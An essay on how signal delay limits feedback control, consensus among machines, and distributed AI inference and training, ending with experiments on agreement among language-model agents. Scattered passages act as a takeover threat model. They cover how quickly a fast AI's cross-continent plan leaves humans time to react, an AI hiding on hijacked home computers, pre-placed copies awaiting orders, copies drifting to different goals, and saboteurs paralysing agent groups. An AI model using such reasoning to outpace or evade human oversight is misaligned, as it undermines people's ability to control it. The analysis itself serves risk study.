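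Every pattern has to meet the boat's condition, so gλmaxτ must be below π/2. For g = 1, *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (Liao, Maama and Aziz-Alaoui, 2023) gives this limit as τ < π/(2λmax). A higher gain speeds up the gradual pattern, but the sharp pattern limits how high designers can set it.

In a ring of 100 machines, where each hears from its two neighbours after a delay of 0.15 s, λmax is 4 and λ2 is 0.0039. The gain can be at most π/(2 × 4 × 0.15), or 2.6 per second, so the gradual pattern fades at about 0.0103 per second. The disagreement takes 97 s to fall by a factor of e, to 37 percent of its original size, and almost five minutes to fall to 5 percent. This time grows with the square of the number of machines, so a ring of 1,000 needs 2 hours and 40 minutes for each factor of e. If all 100 machines hear from all the others, every eigenvalue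 above zero is 100, so there is no slow pattern and the disagreement falls to 5 percent in about 0.7 s.

Most of that speed is available with far fewer links. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, report that in networks of 1,000 machines with ten links each, linking machines at random instead of to their nearest neighbours can raise λ2 by a factor of more than 1,500. λmax hardly changes, because it is never more than twice the largest number of links any machine has. A hub with many links does raise λmax, so the star in the table, where 99 machines have links only to the hundredth, is slower than it looks.

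| Network, with a delay of 0.15 s | λ2 | λmax | Time for disagreement to fall to 37 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 100 | 0.0039 | 4 | 97 s |
| Star of 100 | 1 | 100 | about 9 s |
| All-to-all, 100 machines | 100 | 100 | about 0.3 s |
| 1,000 machines, ten nearest neighbours each | 0.0022 | 13.5 | about 10 min |
| 1,000 machines, ten random links each | over 3 | at most 20 | under 1 s |

Machines on the internet can reach distant machines almost as easily as near ones, so they have no reason to use a ring. Small drones with short-range radios might have to use one, but even then much of the slowness comes from the averaging rule. If each machine in the ring of 100 forwards every value it receives, all the values reach every machine in 50 hops, or 7.5 s, and each machine can compute the average itself.

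The delay limit also assumes that each machine uses a delayed value for itself as well as for its neighbours. This happens when a distant computer makes the comparison, but a drone that measures its own heading knows it almost at once. If it compares its current heading with its neighbours' delayed ones, it always moves towards values they recently had. The group's headings then stay within their recent range, however long the delay. They may settle on a value slightly different from the original average, and the ring is still slow, because disagreement takes at least 76 s to shrink by a factor of e even at a very high gain.

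Vehicles have momentum, so a command changes their acceleration, and a long enough delay can destabilise them under either rule. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (Cepeda-Gomez, 2018) compares the two rules for such machines. If each machine uses delayed values of its own position and speed, the tolerable delay shrinks as the group grows, because λmax can be as large as the number of machines. If each uses current values instead, the same delay limit applies to every connected network, whatever its size.

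The all-to-all result holds only if extra links don't add to the delay. At 20 megabits per second, receiving a one-kilobyte message from each of 99 other agents takes 40 ms, which is tolerable, but receiving one from each of a million takes 400 s. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato prove in *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (2021) that if delays increase fast enough with the number of links, a network of nearest neighbours can outperform one that links all agents to each other. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) similarly finds that linking all agents is best when the delay is constant, and that otherwise the best number of links depends on how quickly the delay grows as links are added.

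Plain averaging is also easy to sabotage. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that one machine that never changes its value draws all the others to that value, and two such machines with different values prevent agreement. The Byzantine protocols described in the last section tolerate false messages from almost a third of the group.

### Errors that grow along a convoy

Each vehicle in a convoy uses a feedback loop to follow the one ahead. Even if every vehicle is stable by itself, a small wobble at the front can grow from one vehicle to the next until those at the back brake hard or collide. Engineers call a convoy "string stable" if wobbles do not grow along it.

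In a simple model, each vehicle sets its speed to the gap ahead divided by h, so that it follows h seconds behind, and it knows the gap as it was τ seconds ago. This is the boat's equation with a gain of 1/h, so a single follower is stable if h is more than 0.64τ. A wobble of angular frequency ω changes in size from one vehicle to the next by the factor

1/√(1 − 2ωh·sin(ωτ) + ω²h²)

The wobble does not grow if ωh is at least 2·sin(ωτ). Since sin(ωτ) never exceeds ωτ and is very close to it for slow wobbles, this holds at every frequency only if the gap h is at least 2τ. That is about three times the gap that would keep one follower stable. At h = 1.5τ, the worst wobble grows by 19 percent per vehicle, so a wobble of ten centimetres at the front reaches about three metres at the twentieth follower.

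With a loop delay of 0.2 s, the vehicles must stay at least 0.4 s apart, which is 11 m at 100 km/h. If a computer on another continent controlled them with a loop delay of 0.5 s, they would need at least 28 m. Real vehicles need larger gaps because they take time to change speed. The gaps can be shorter if the leader broadcasts its speed to the whole convoy, because information about a speed change then doesn't have to pass down the chain. Intercontinental delay is easy to avoid because vehicles on the same stretch of road can measure their own gaps and communicate by radio.

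### Errors that double unless something corrects them

A balanced stick falls over if nobody corrects it. In an unstable process like this, with growth rate p, an error grows by a factor of e^(pt) in t seconds, so it doubles every 0.69/p seconds. For a weight on top of a light stick of length L metres, p = √(9.8/L), which is 3.1 per second for a 1 m stick and 9.9 per second for a 10 cm one. Leong and Doyle (2016) note in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that a short stick is harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer, although people expect tall things to be less stable.

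The delay margin of a process is the longest delay D for which one fixed controller can keep the process stable at every delay from zero up to D. Middleton and Miller proved that if a process has one real growth rate p, the margin is at most 2/p. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, add that this limit cannot be lowered when errors grow in only this way. The margin is at most 0.64 s for the 1 m stick and 0.20 s for the 10 cm one. An ordinary stick, whose weight is spread along its length, behaves like one with all its weight at two thirds of its height, so an ordinary 1 m stick has a margin of about 0.52 s. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 s as a typical delay for a person balancing a stick by eye, which fits the fact that people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

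The theorem covers only linear time-invariant controllers, which always apply the same rule and respond to twice the error with twice the correction. It also requires the same controller to work at every delay in the range. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) points out that engineers who are not restricted to linear time-invariant controllers can design for any delay bound they choose in advance. The 2/p limit therefore applies to simple controllers when the delay is unknown, and does not rule out control over longer distances.

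A known, fixed delay is easier still, because the controller can predict where the stick will be when its next command arrives. It calculates this from the latest measurement and a list of the commands it has sent that have not yet taken effect, then chooses the command for that position. In principle this works at any fixed delay.

Prediction cannot correct for a gust of wind that nobody has measured yet. The stick's lean grows by a factor of about e^(pτ) before the first correction can arrive. With a loop delay of 0.2 s, one degree becomes 1.9 degrees for the 1 m stick and 7.2 degrees for the 10 cm stick. With 0.4 s, it becomes 3.5 degrees for the long stick, and the short one has nearly fallen over. An unforeseen change in the delay does similar harm, because the controller then predicts for the wrong moment.

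Leong and Doyle show that the controller must also amplify some measurement errors by at least e^(pτ), and that a more refined design can only move the problem to other frequencies. This minimum also depends on what the controller measures. By their formula, it is almost six times as large for someone balancing a light stick with a weight on top who watches the middle of the stick instead of the weight.

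| Unstable process | Error doubles every | Delay margin, at most | Growth during a 200 ms delay | Minimum data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a 10 cm stick | 0.07 s | 0.20 s | 7.2 times | 14 bits/s |
| Weight on a 1 m stick | 0.22 s | 0.64 s | 1.9 times | 4.5 bits/s |
| Weight on a 10 m pole | 0.70 s | 2.0 s | 1.2 times | 1.4 bits/s |
| Fault that doubles every minute | 1 min | 2.9 min | 1.002 times | 1 bit/min |
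| Fault that doubles every day | 1 day | 2.9 days | practically none | 1 bit/day |

The delay margin is at most 2.9 doubling times. An intercontinental delay therefore matters a great deal for processes that double within a few tenths of a second, but hardly at all for those that take a minute to double.

### How many bits a loop needs

The last column of the table comes from the data-rate theorem, which gives the lowest data rate that can keep an unstable process under control. If the controller knows the error only to within one metre, that uncertainty grows to two metres in the time the error takes to double. One bit identifying which half of the range contains the error brings the uncertainty back to one metre. The loop therefore needs one bit per doubling time, or about 1.44p bits a second, plus some margin for new disturbances.

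Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which the sensor sends one bit per step. At each step the error grows by half, and a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the error is positive. If it is, the controller subtracts 1.5, and if not, it adds 1.5. Without correction, an error between 0 and 2 would become one between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative errors with the signs reversed, so an error that starts at zero always stays between −2 and 2.

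Occasional huge disturbances would defeat such a simple scheme. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018), Kostina, Peres and colleagues have the sensor use some of its bits to report whether the error is still in the expected range. If it is not, the controller searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again. They prove that if the error grows by a factor *a* between messages, the sensor needs exactly ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. For any *a* below 2, one bit per message is enough. The result also holds with a constant delay, and when the channel loses a small fraction of the messages.

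For a single process on a modern link, delay nearly always becomes a problem long before bandwidth does. Stabilizing the 1 m stick takes only about 4.5 bits a second, and the cheaper Starlink plan described earlier can upload 20 million, but a one-second delay exceeds the stick's delay margin.

The theorem's minimum covers only perfectly coded information about the error, and real systems send far more. Sending video of the stick would take millions of bits a second, so a camera beside it would have to calculate the lean itself. Network packets also carry addresses and other overhead. Sending 50 packets of 64 bytes each second for one stick takes 25,600 bits a second, more than 5,000 times the minimum. A million sticks sharing one link would need 4.5 megabits per second at the theoretical minimum, but 25.6 gigabits per second with these packets. If the link cannot carry them all, packets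 wait in a queue, which adds delay.

Imperfect knowledge of the process also raises the required data rate. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, derive a minimum for a common class of controllers. By their formula, controlling an error known to triple at each step takes at least 1.58 bits per step. If the growth factor could be anything from 2.65 to 3.35, the minimum is 1.88 bits, which is more than the 1.74 bits for a factor known to be 3.35.

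Shannon capacity, the usual measure of a channel's quality, is the highest rate at which the channel can deliver data with as few errors as desired if the receiver can wait long enough. A feedback loop can't wait, so control over an unreliable channel needs a different measure. Suppose the stick's error doubles between messages and the channel loses one message in four at random. The chance of n losses in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, but the squared error grows by a factor of 4ⁿ during them. Long runs of losses therefore add as much to the average squared error as short ones, and the average grows without limit, even if every message that arrives carries unlimited detail. Sahai and Mitter replace Shannon capacity with anytime capacity, which requires the chance that a bit is still wrong to fall fast enough as the bit ages.

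Sending messages ten times as often solves the problem in this example, because the error grows by only 7 percent between messages. This works only if the messages are lost independently. If congestion or jamming blocks all messages for a second, the 1 m stick's error grows by a factor of 23, however many messages the sensor sends.

### Fast local loops under slow supervision

Engineers usually avoid these limits by putting the fast loop inside the machine and leaving the slow tasks to a distant controller. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same arrangement in aircraft, robots, power grids, the internet and bacteria, and describe it in three layers. A decision layer chooses goals, such as which places to visit. A planning layer turns the goals into a path. A feedback layer keeps the machine on that path despite gusts and bumps, and sends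 the planning layer a measure of how far the machine has strayed. Higher layers do more complicated work and update less often, while the feedback layer has to be simple enough to run at high speed.

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, work out why this arrangement performs so well. They start with a process whose errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves and which receives a disturbance of at most one unit per time step. Whatever the controller does, the worst-case error is at least

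max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

The loop can carry R bits per step. T is its total delay minus the advance warning, both measured in steps. The advance warning is the time between learning of a disturbance and when its effect begins. With T = 2 and R = 3, the error can reach 2.14. Doubling R lowers this only to 2.02, while removing one step of delay lowers it to 1.14. Three steps of warning would remove the delay's contribution to the error, leaving 0.14.

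The main example is a mountain biker, who can see bends in the trail well ahead but feels bumps only when hitting them. A fast, crude reflex loop handles the bumps, and a slow, precise planning loop handles the bends. The total error is the sum of the two loops' errors, and volunteers in a driving game showed roughly this pattern. Suppose the bumps are a tenth the size of the bends, the reflex loop has a delay of two steps and carries two bits per step, and the planning loop has a delay of ten steps and carries eight bits per step. If the rider sees each bend more than ten steps ahead, the worst-case error is about 0.24 units. If the planning loop had to handle the bumps as well, the worst-case error would be about 1.0 units.

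Human eyes have similar layers. If you hold your head still and move a hand from side to side in front of your face, the hand starts to blur at one or two swings a second, because the eyes follow a moving object using visual feedback, which has a delay of about 100 ms. If you keep the hand still and shake your head instead, according to Nakahira and colleagues, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 swings a second, because signals from the inner ear reach the eye muscles in about 10 ms. The nerve from the inner ear has some 20,000 thick, fast fibres, while the optic nerve has about a million thin, slow ones, which carry much more detail.

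For machines under distant control, the same formula means that a slow supervisor loses no accuracy if it gets enough warning. A computer on another continent can plan a truck's route around a closed bridge if the closure is reported minutes ahead, and so can a language model that needs ten minutes to answer. Neither could steer the truck around a child who runs into the road, so the truck needs its own sensors and software for that.

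Layering helps only with disturbances that the local layer can handle. A drone that keeps itself level and clear of trees can wait ten minutes for its next destination. But if somebody throws a net over it and its onboard software has no response, even a perfect instruction 200 ms later will probably come too late. Matni and colleagues write that engineers still lack a coherent theory for designing the layers together, and they list handling uncertainty across layers as an important open problem.

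## Estimates of how far apart the parts of one mind can be

The planner that gives a drone its next destination may well sit in a single building, but an AI could also spread its own thinking over several continents. How well that works depends on how the delay between the parts compares with how fast they think. Futurists have estimated the effect of this delay for minds far faster than any that exist, and engineers have begun to measure it on today's models.

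### Signal time and thinking time

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, futures researcher Anders Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one part needs for one processing step. Signals take between a few milliseconds and 100 ms to cross a human brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio lies between 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor it is about 0.3.

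If a signal has to cross a system in about one processing step, the system can't be much wider than the distance light travels in that time. For a step of one nanosecond, that is about 30 cm. Light takes about 0.04 s to cross a sphere the size of the Earth, so a system that large could run at about 25 steps a second with all its parts synchronized.

That figure assumes that signals travel straight through the planet at the speed of light in a vacuum. A signal in ordinary fibre takes 100 ms to reach the far side of the Earth, which would allow 10 steps a second, and the slow route between New Zealand and South Africa would allow about 5. A planet-wide mind that thinks at human speed still looks possible by this standard, because some signals inside a human brain also take 100 ms.

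### Thinking faster makes the world larger

Any delay seems longer to a faster mind. If an AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, it does a second's worth of human thinking, or one subjective second, in a microsecond. Light travels 300 m in that time, so its speed per subjective second is roughly that of a jet airliner. A message that takes 150 ms to reach another continent takes 150,000 subjective seconds, or 1.7 days. At a billion-fold speed-up, light covers 30 cm per subjective second and the same message takes almost five subjective years.

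| Speed of thought | A 150 ms message seems to take | Greatest distance for a reply within two subjective seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.15 s | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 times human | 2.5 minutes | 300 km |
| 1 million times human | 1.7 days | 300 m |
| 1 billion times human | 4.8 years | 30 cm |

Some futurists conclude that a single global decision-maker becomes unlikely at a billion-fold speed-up, because each region would go through years of its own history between messages.

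Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, expects communities to shrink at much lower speed-ups. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he imagines human minds running on computers and assumes that they want replies within two subjective seconds, as on a telephone call. At a million-fold speed-up, they must live within 300 m of each other. He pictures them in a hollow sphere in the deep ocean, where water can carry off the heat. If each mind needs a computer the size of a coffee cup, the sphere holds about 28 million minds. Every further tenfold speed-up divides the sphere's diameter by ten and its population by a hundred, so at a hundred-million-fold speed-up only 2,800 minds could live together.

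These sizes depend on the two-second limit. The economist Robin Hanson (2016) considers similar minds in *The Age of Em*, where he calls them ems, short for brain emulations. He estimates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signal delays have to be shorter than their reaction times. Under Henson's rule, they could be up to 300 km apart.

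In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson also doubts that the speed of conversation determines the size of a community. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and they still have many separate cultures now that they can call each other across the world. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. Hanson expects some groups of ems to be small enough for easy conversation, but he also expects important dealings on larger scales. He adds that running a mind a million times faster should cost about a million times as much, which many ems could not afford.

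The historical argument is convincing for a million-fold speed-up, since a delay of 1.7 days is short by the standards of most empires. It is weaker for a billion-fold speed-up, because the delay of almost five years is longer than the three years Magellan's expedition spent out of touch with home, Henson's example of an extreme delay. Henson also blames failed communications for part of the break-up of the Roman Empire, though he isn't sure how far such examples apply to very fast minds.

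Sandberg instead proposes that small, fast groups can stay synchronized internally and exchange results with each other more slowly, as parts of a larger, slower system. The system as a whole may then run at a convenient speed for dealing with the outside world, even if that world seems frozen to the individual groups. Aircraft and robots already use a similar arrangement, with fast control loops under slow planners.

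### Waiting while people react

Critics of these arguments object that impatience is a human trait, and that an AI with a goal on the other side of the world would accept whatever delay the goal required. A program can pause until a reply arrives and experiences nothing in the meantime. One of Henson's readers suggests that a mind running a thousand times faster could instead manage a thousand times as many projects at once.

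The time human opponents have to respond to an AI's plan depends on how long the plan takes on an ordinary clock, however long it seems to the AI. Suppose a plan needs 20 exchanges between continents, with an hour of thinking at human speed before each one. Each exchange consists of a message and a reply, which take 150 ms each. At human speed the plan takes 20 hours. At a thousand times human speed it takes 78 seconds, and at a million times, 6.1 seconds. An AI that thinks a billion times as fast as a person would still need 6 seconds for the messages and replies, which would seem to it like 190 years.

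Extra speed helps less and less once messages take up most of the plan's time. A designer who wants a faster result then has to reduce the number of exchanges. With a single exchange, the plan would take about a third of a second.

Delays matter more when machines compete with each other than when they compete with people. An AI in one building could think through many moves while a rival spread over three continents waited for signals from its own parts. Henson cites trading companies that have already moved their computers into buildings near New York's main internet connections because they were losing trades to a lag of a few microseconds. A lag that short would not matter against a person who needs half a second to click a mouse.

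### One model in several places

Today's AI systems are much slower than the minds in these estimates. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took 12.5 seconds to produce a short answer, and a message's round trip to another continent adds only about 0.3 seconds, or 2 percent. Copies of a model that send each other finished answers can therefore work together from anywhere on Earth with little loss of speed.

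Running a single copy in several places is much harder because its parts have to exchange data for every token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often 80 or more in large models. Designers can split each layer across several machines, but *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that the machines must then combine their results at every layer and incur the network delay each time. With 80 layers and a 150 ms delay, one token would take at least 12 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take at least an hour and 40 minutes.

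Giving each site a block of consecutive layers is faster, because data then crosses the network only between blocks. If two continents each hold half of the model, every token needs one round trip of 0.3 s, which allows about three tokens a second. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of such a split, with part of the model on a local machine and the rest on rented chips in Texas. The model generated 11 to 17 tokens a second when the round trip took 80 to 100 ms, and 1.2 when it took 200 to 400 ms. The chips were in Texas in both cases, but in the slower one the rental company sent all its traffic through servers in Virginia.

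Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. If the small model drafts K tokens and a fraction p of them are kept, each round trip yields 1 + pK tokens, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). With ten drafted tokens, of which 70 percent are kept, each trip yields eight tokens. A model split between the two continents could then write up to 27 tokens a second, about half of GPT-6 Astra's speed. In the paper's tests with simulated delays, a split model that used this and other improvements stayed fast enough for conversation at 100 ms in each direction, while a plain split became too slow beyond about 25 ms.

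*WANSpec* (2026) applies the same method between distant cloud regions, moving some of the guessing to wherever chips are free. The measured network delays between the regions were steady, so they did not explain why the wait for the first token varied so much.

An AI with access to large servers has little reason to split itself. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of one server with eight of the largest AI chips, so each continent can have a complete copy. Splitting is mainly useful on machines too small to hold the whole model, such as home computers. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) tested a model split among three consumer graphics cards and found that transferring data between them was the main source of delay. An AI hiding on hijacked home computers would therefore probably think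 slowly.

### Sending a copy or sending an order

Copying a one-terabyte model to another continent at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. That is more than 5,000 times as long as sending a short order the same distance, which takes about 150 ms. An AI that has already placed copies of itself around the world needs to send only the order.

A copy that is going to continue its training needs both the model and the training software's running records of how each parameter has been changing. Together these are about three times the size of the model, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). For the same terabyte model, transferring them would take at least 40 minutes.

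Copies can share experience much faster by sending each other written notes. A text of 850,000 tokens, as long as several long novels, is about four megabytes. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second takes 3 ms, plus the travel time. The receiving copy takes longer to process it, about 17 seconds for a model like GPT-6 Sol.

### Training over long distances

Notes leave the model unchanged. For distant copies to learn as one model, they must combine the changes to their parameters, which requires sending far more data. In ordinary training, each copy works on different examples and calculates how every parameter should change. After every step, the copies must average these changes before any can continue.

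Training a large AI model over home internet connections would take far too long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a training method published in 2023, lets each copy of a model train alone for many steps before the copies combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that up to 500 steps between exchanges caused only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to having a third less computing power. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation to reach the same result.

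Douillard and colleagues at Google developed a version in which the copies never wait for each other. The software divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one per step in the background, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. They simulated training a five-billion-parameter model across eight datacentres, with steps of one second. Ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. The new method needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if the software also compressed each value it sent from 16 bits to 4.

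They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States, about as fast as in a single datacentre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The links had a capacity of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between datacentres can provide (Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning ordinary training over such distances would reserve more bandwidth.

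Volunteers on ordinary internet connections have trained larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that up to 20 participants trained together, each with at least eight large AI chips. In each round, the participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds combining their changes, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The software compressed the changes more than 146-fold before sending them. The model's scores on standard tests are broadly comparable to those of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a central cluster on nearly twice as much text.

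A delay of 150 ms is negligible beside 20 minutes of separate training, but delay matters more when each participant holds only part of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and trained it for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The machines achieved 63 percent of a central cluster's efficiency. Their speed depended on network delay and the type of graphics card, while bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference.

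Avraham and colleagues used tests with simulated connections to choose a maximum round trip of 80 ms for participants, which the route between the eastern United States and the Netherlands would slightly exceed. They expect delay to matter less for larger models, because each stage has more computing to do while data is in transit.

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, and Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. It attributes this more to a shortage of available chips than to the network. Companies with their own fibre can train at a much larger scale. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI judges it technically feasible to train one model at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre, using 10 gigawatts of power.

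### Copies that grow apart

Copies of a model that train separately become different models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the more training steps they take alone, the further they diverge and the worse the result of averaging them.

Small errors can have the same effect if nobody corrects them. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that trained a tiny model of 22,000 parameters over imperfect links. Each site received a slightly different version of every update. The model's error was 0.8 percent higher than with perfect links after 40 rounds and 28.6 percent higher after 640. When the sites received an exact copy of the shared model every ten rounds, the error after 640 rounds was 0.9 percent higher than with perfect links, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

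Copies of a model may not need to agree perfectly during training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exchange among all copies with partial exchanges that keep disagreement between copies low. Its results range from comparable to very close to those of the original method. The paper also warns that training can become unstable if copies miss exchanges and nothing else limits their disagreement.

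These experiments measure how well a model predicts text or solves a task, not whether copies develop different goals. A model could lose accuracy without changing its goals, or the reverse. The intervals that work in training, from 24 steps to a few hundred, are therefore only a rough guide to how often copies would have to synchronise to keep the same goals.

Copies with fixed parameters can't diverge in this way, and most models in use today keep their parameters fixed between releases. Such copies can still make different plans because they see different things and keep different notes. After a day, two copies guarding different bridges might disagree about which bridge matters more. Exchanging notes every few minutes would probably prevent most such disagreements, and the messages would be small.

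Hanson expects similar problems among ems, which begin to diverge as soon as they are copied. He predicts that copies of the same person will form clans whose members trust each other more than identical twins do, and that these clans will avoid having members argue or compete. In his scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work. Each exists for a single task, often of about an hour, and has little time to diverge. An AI could use the same method, copying one original for each task and deleting the copies afterwards.

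Very fast learning would make drift harder to control. If copies could learn a million times faster than the participants in Covenant-72B, they would do 20 minutes' worth of separate training in 1.2 ms. Each copy would complete 125 such periods in the 150 ms a message takes to arrive. The copies would have to learn more slowly, stop to wait for each other, or accept becoming different minds.

In current systems, copies are more likely to drift apart because of a long network partition than because of the speed of light. In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, a copy that has been cut off for too long replaces its state with that of a healthy copy and loses what it learned alone. This works because every copy follows the same rule. Copies that had developed different goals while cut off might not agree on which of them should be overwritten.

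## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

Copies of a model that have diverged could try to resolve their differences by exchanging messages. Researchers have recently tested how well AI agents, meaning language models that read messages and act on their own output, reach agreement this way. Small models often fail even when every message arrives on time. The largest team of agents to succeed so far relied mostly on ordinary software to reach agreement.

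### Choosing a number together

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents choose a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number and has no preference about which number wins. In each round it proposes a number with a short justification, reads the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its agents then hold the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. The simulated network delivers every message in every round, so the agents face none of the uncertainty that the impossibility theorems rely on.

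The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, open Alibaba models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 runs without a saboteur, 41.6 percent of the groups succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong answer.

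The agents could agree every time with a simple programmed rule: if each adopts the lowest number proposed in the first round, all of them hold the same number after one exchange. The models had no such rule. They were instructed to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help when sixteen agents start with mostly different numbers. The experiment therefore measures how well these models improvise, and provides little evidence about groups that fix a rule in advance.

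In some runs, the instructions warned that saboteurs might be present, although there were none. Qwen3-14B groups given this warning took twice as long to agree and succeeded in 59.1 percent of runs, compared with 75.4 percent without it.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The success rate collapsed with just one saboteur. The groups still rarely settled on a bad value, but they kept talking until time ran out. These saboteurs were weaker than those in the theorems, because they had to send everyone the same message and could not block other agents' messages. One saboteur among nine agents is also well below the one-third limit for Byzantine protocols.

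A single saboteur could not have won by voting, because six of the nine votes were enough to end the game and eight of the agents were honest. It had to confuse the others, and inconsistencies in their instructions may have helped. One line required all agents to propose the same value, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the stricter line would wait forever if the saboteur never agreed.

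### Ignoring the extremes

Classical theory offers a simple defence against such saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026) tested it in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* on 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model from Meta. The game was similar, except that it ran for a fixed number of rounds and only the final proposals counted, so the agents didn't have to vote to stop. Some saboteurs pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, a program removed the highest and lowest ones, for example the top two and the bottom two when there were two saboteurs.

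With this filter, nearly all groups agreed. At the standard randomness setting, groups with two saboteurs agreed in 10 percent of games without the filter and 100 percent with it. Each figure comes from only ten games, so the percentages are rough, but filtered groups agreed at least 90 percent of the time at every setting. With six saboteurs, no unfiltered group agreed, even when given 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

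The program works without being given the exact number of saboteurs. Anand and Pappas set it to remove six proposals from each end, and all the groups agreed in games with four, two and no saboteurs. Even with no saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent, because each agent received only the few proposals in the middle, which were already close together.

These saboteurs were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme values and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could propose values inside the honest range. The filter also added little when each agent could hear from only some of the others, because honest agents in the network tested usually agreed without it. It also requires numbers, since a plan written in words has no highest or lowest value. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans to future work.

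A defender who hopes to paralyse a hostile group by planting one false member should therefore not rely on the results with Qwen3. The tactic works on small models that improvise, and a short program can stop its crudest version.

### Answers without reasons

Most useful decisions have better and worse answers, and the facts needed to find the better ones may be spread across the group. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested whether agents could combine such facts, using three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, all recent. Four agents estimated how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. Each agent knew one private fact about the coming week. They exchanged estimates for ten rounds, and the median became the group's decision. Gao counted a run as a success if the decision was within one worker of the correct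 answer in every role and the agents' estimates were also within one worker of each other.

The agents succeeded in 91.7 percent of runs when they explained their estimates, but in only 3.3 percent when they sent just the numbers. In principle, an agent can infer something about another's private fact from how far the other's estimate is from the common starting point, but the models hardly ever did. No runs succeeded when the numbers came with a fixed sentence that contained no facts.

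To reach agreement, language-model agents need to exchange explanations, not just numbers as drones do when they average their headings. These explanations use little bandwidth but take time to write and read.

In a harder version, six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract in different units, and that another contract had been cancelled. Only 38.3 percent of the runs with explanations succeeded. In another 30 percent, the median was right but the agents still disagreed, perhaps partly because nobody had told them to agree. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, while the three GPT-5.6 models together succeeded in 10 out of 120.

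More discussion helped much less on the harder task, where the success rate rose only from 31.3 to 38.3 percent. On the easier task, it rose from 36.7 percent after two rounds to 91.7 percent after ten. Some groups reached the right answer but did not keep it. With a faster network, the models that misread the contracts would only have repeated the same mistakes sooner.

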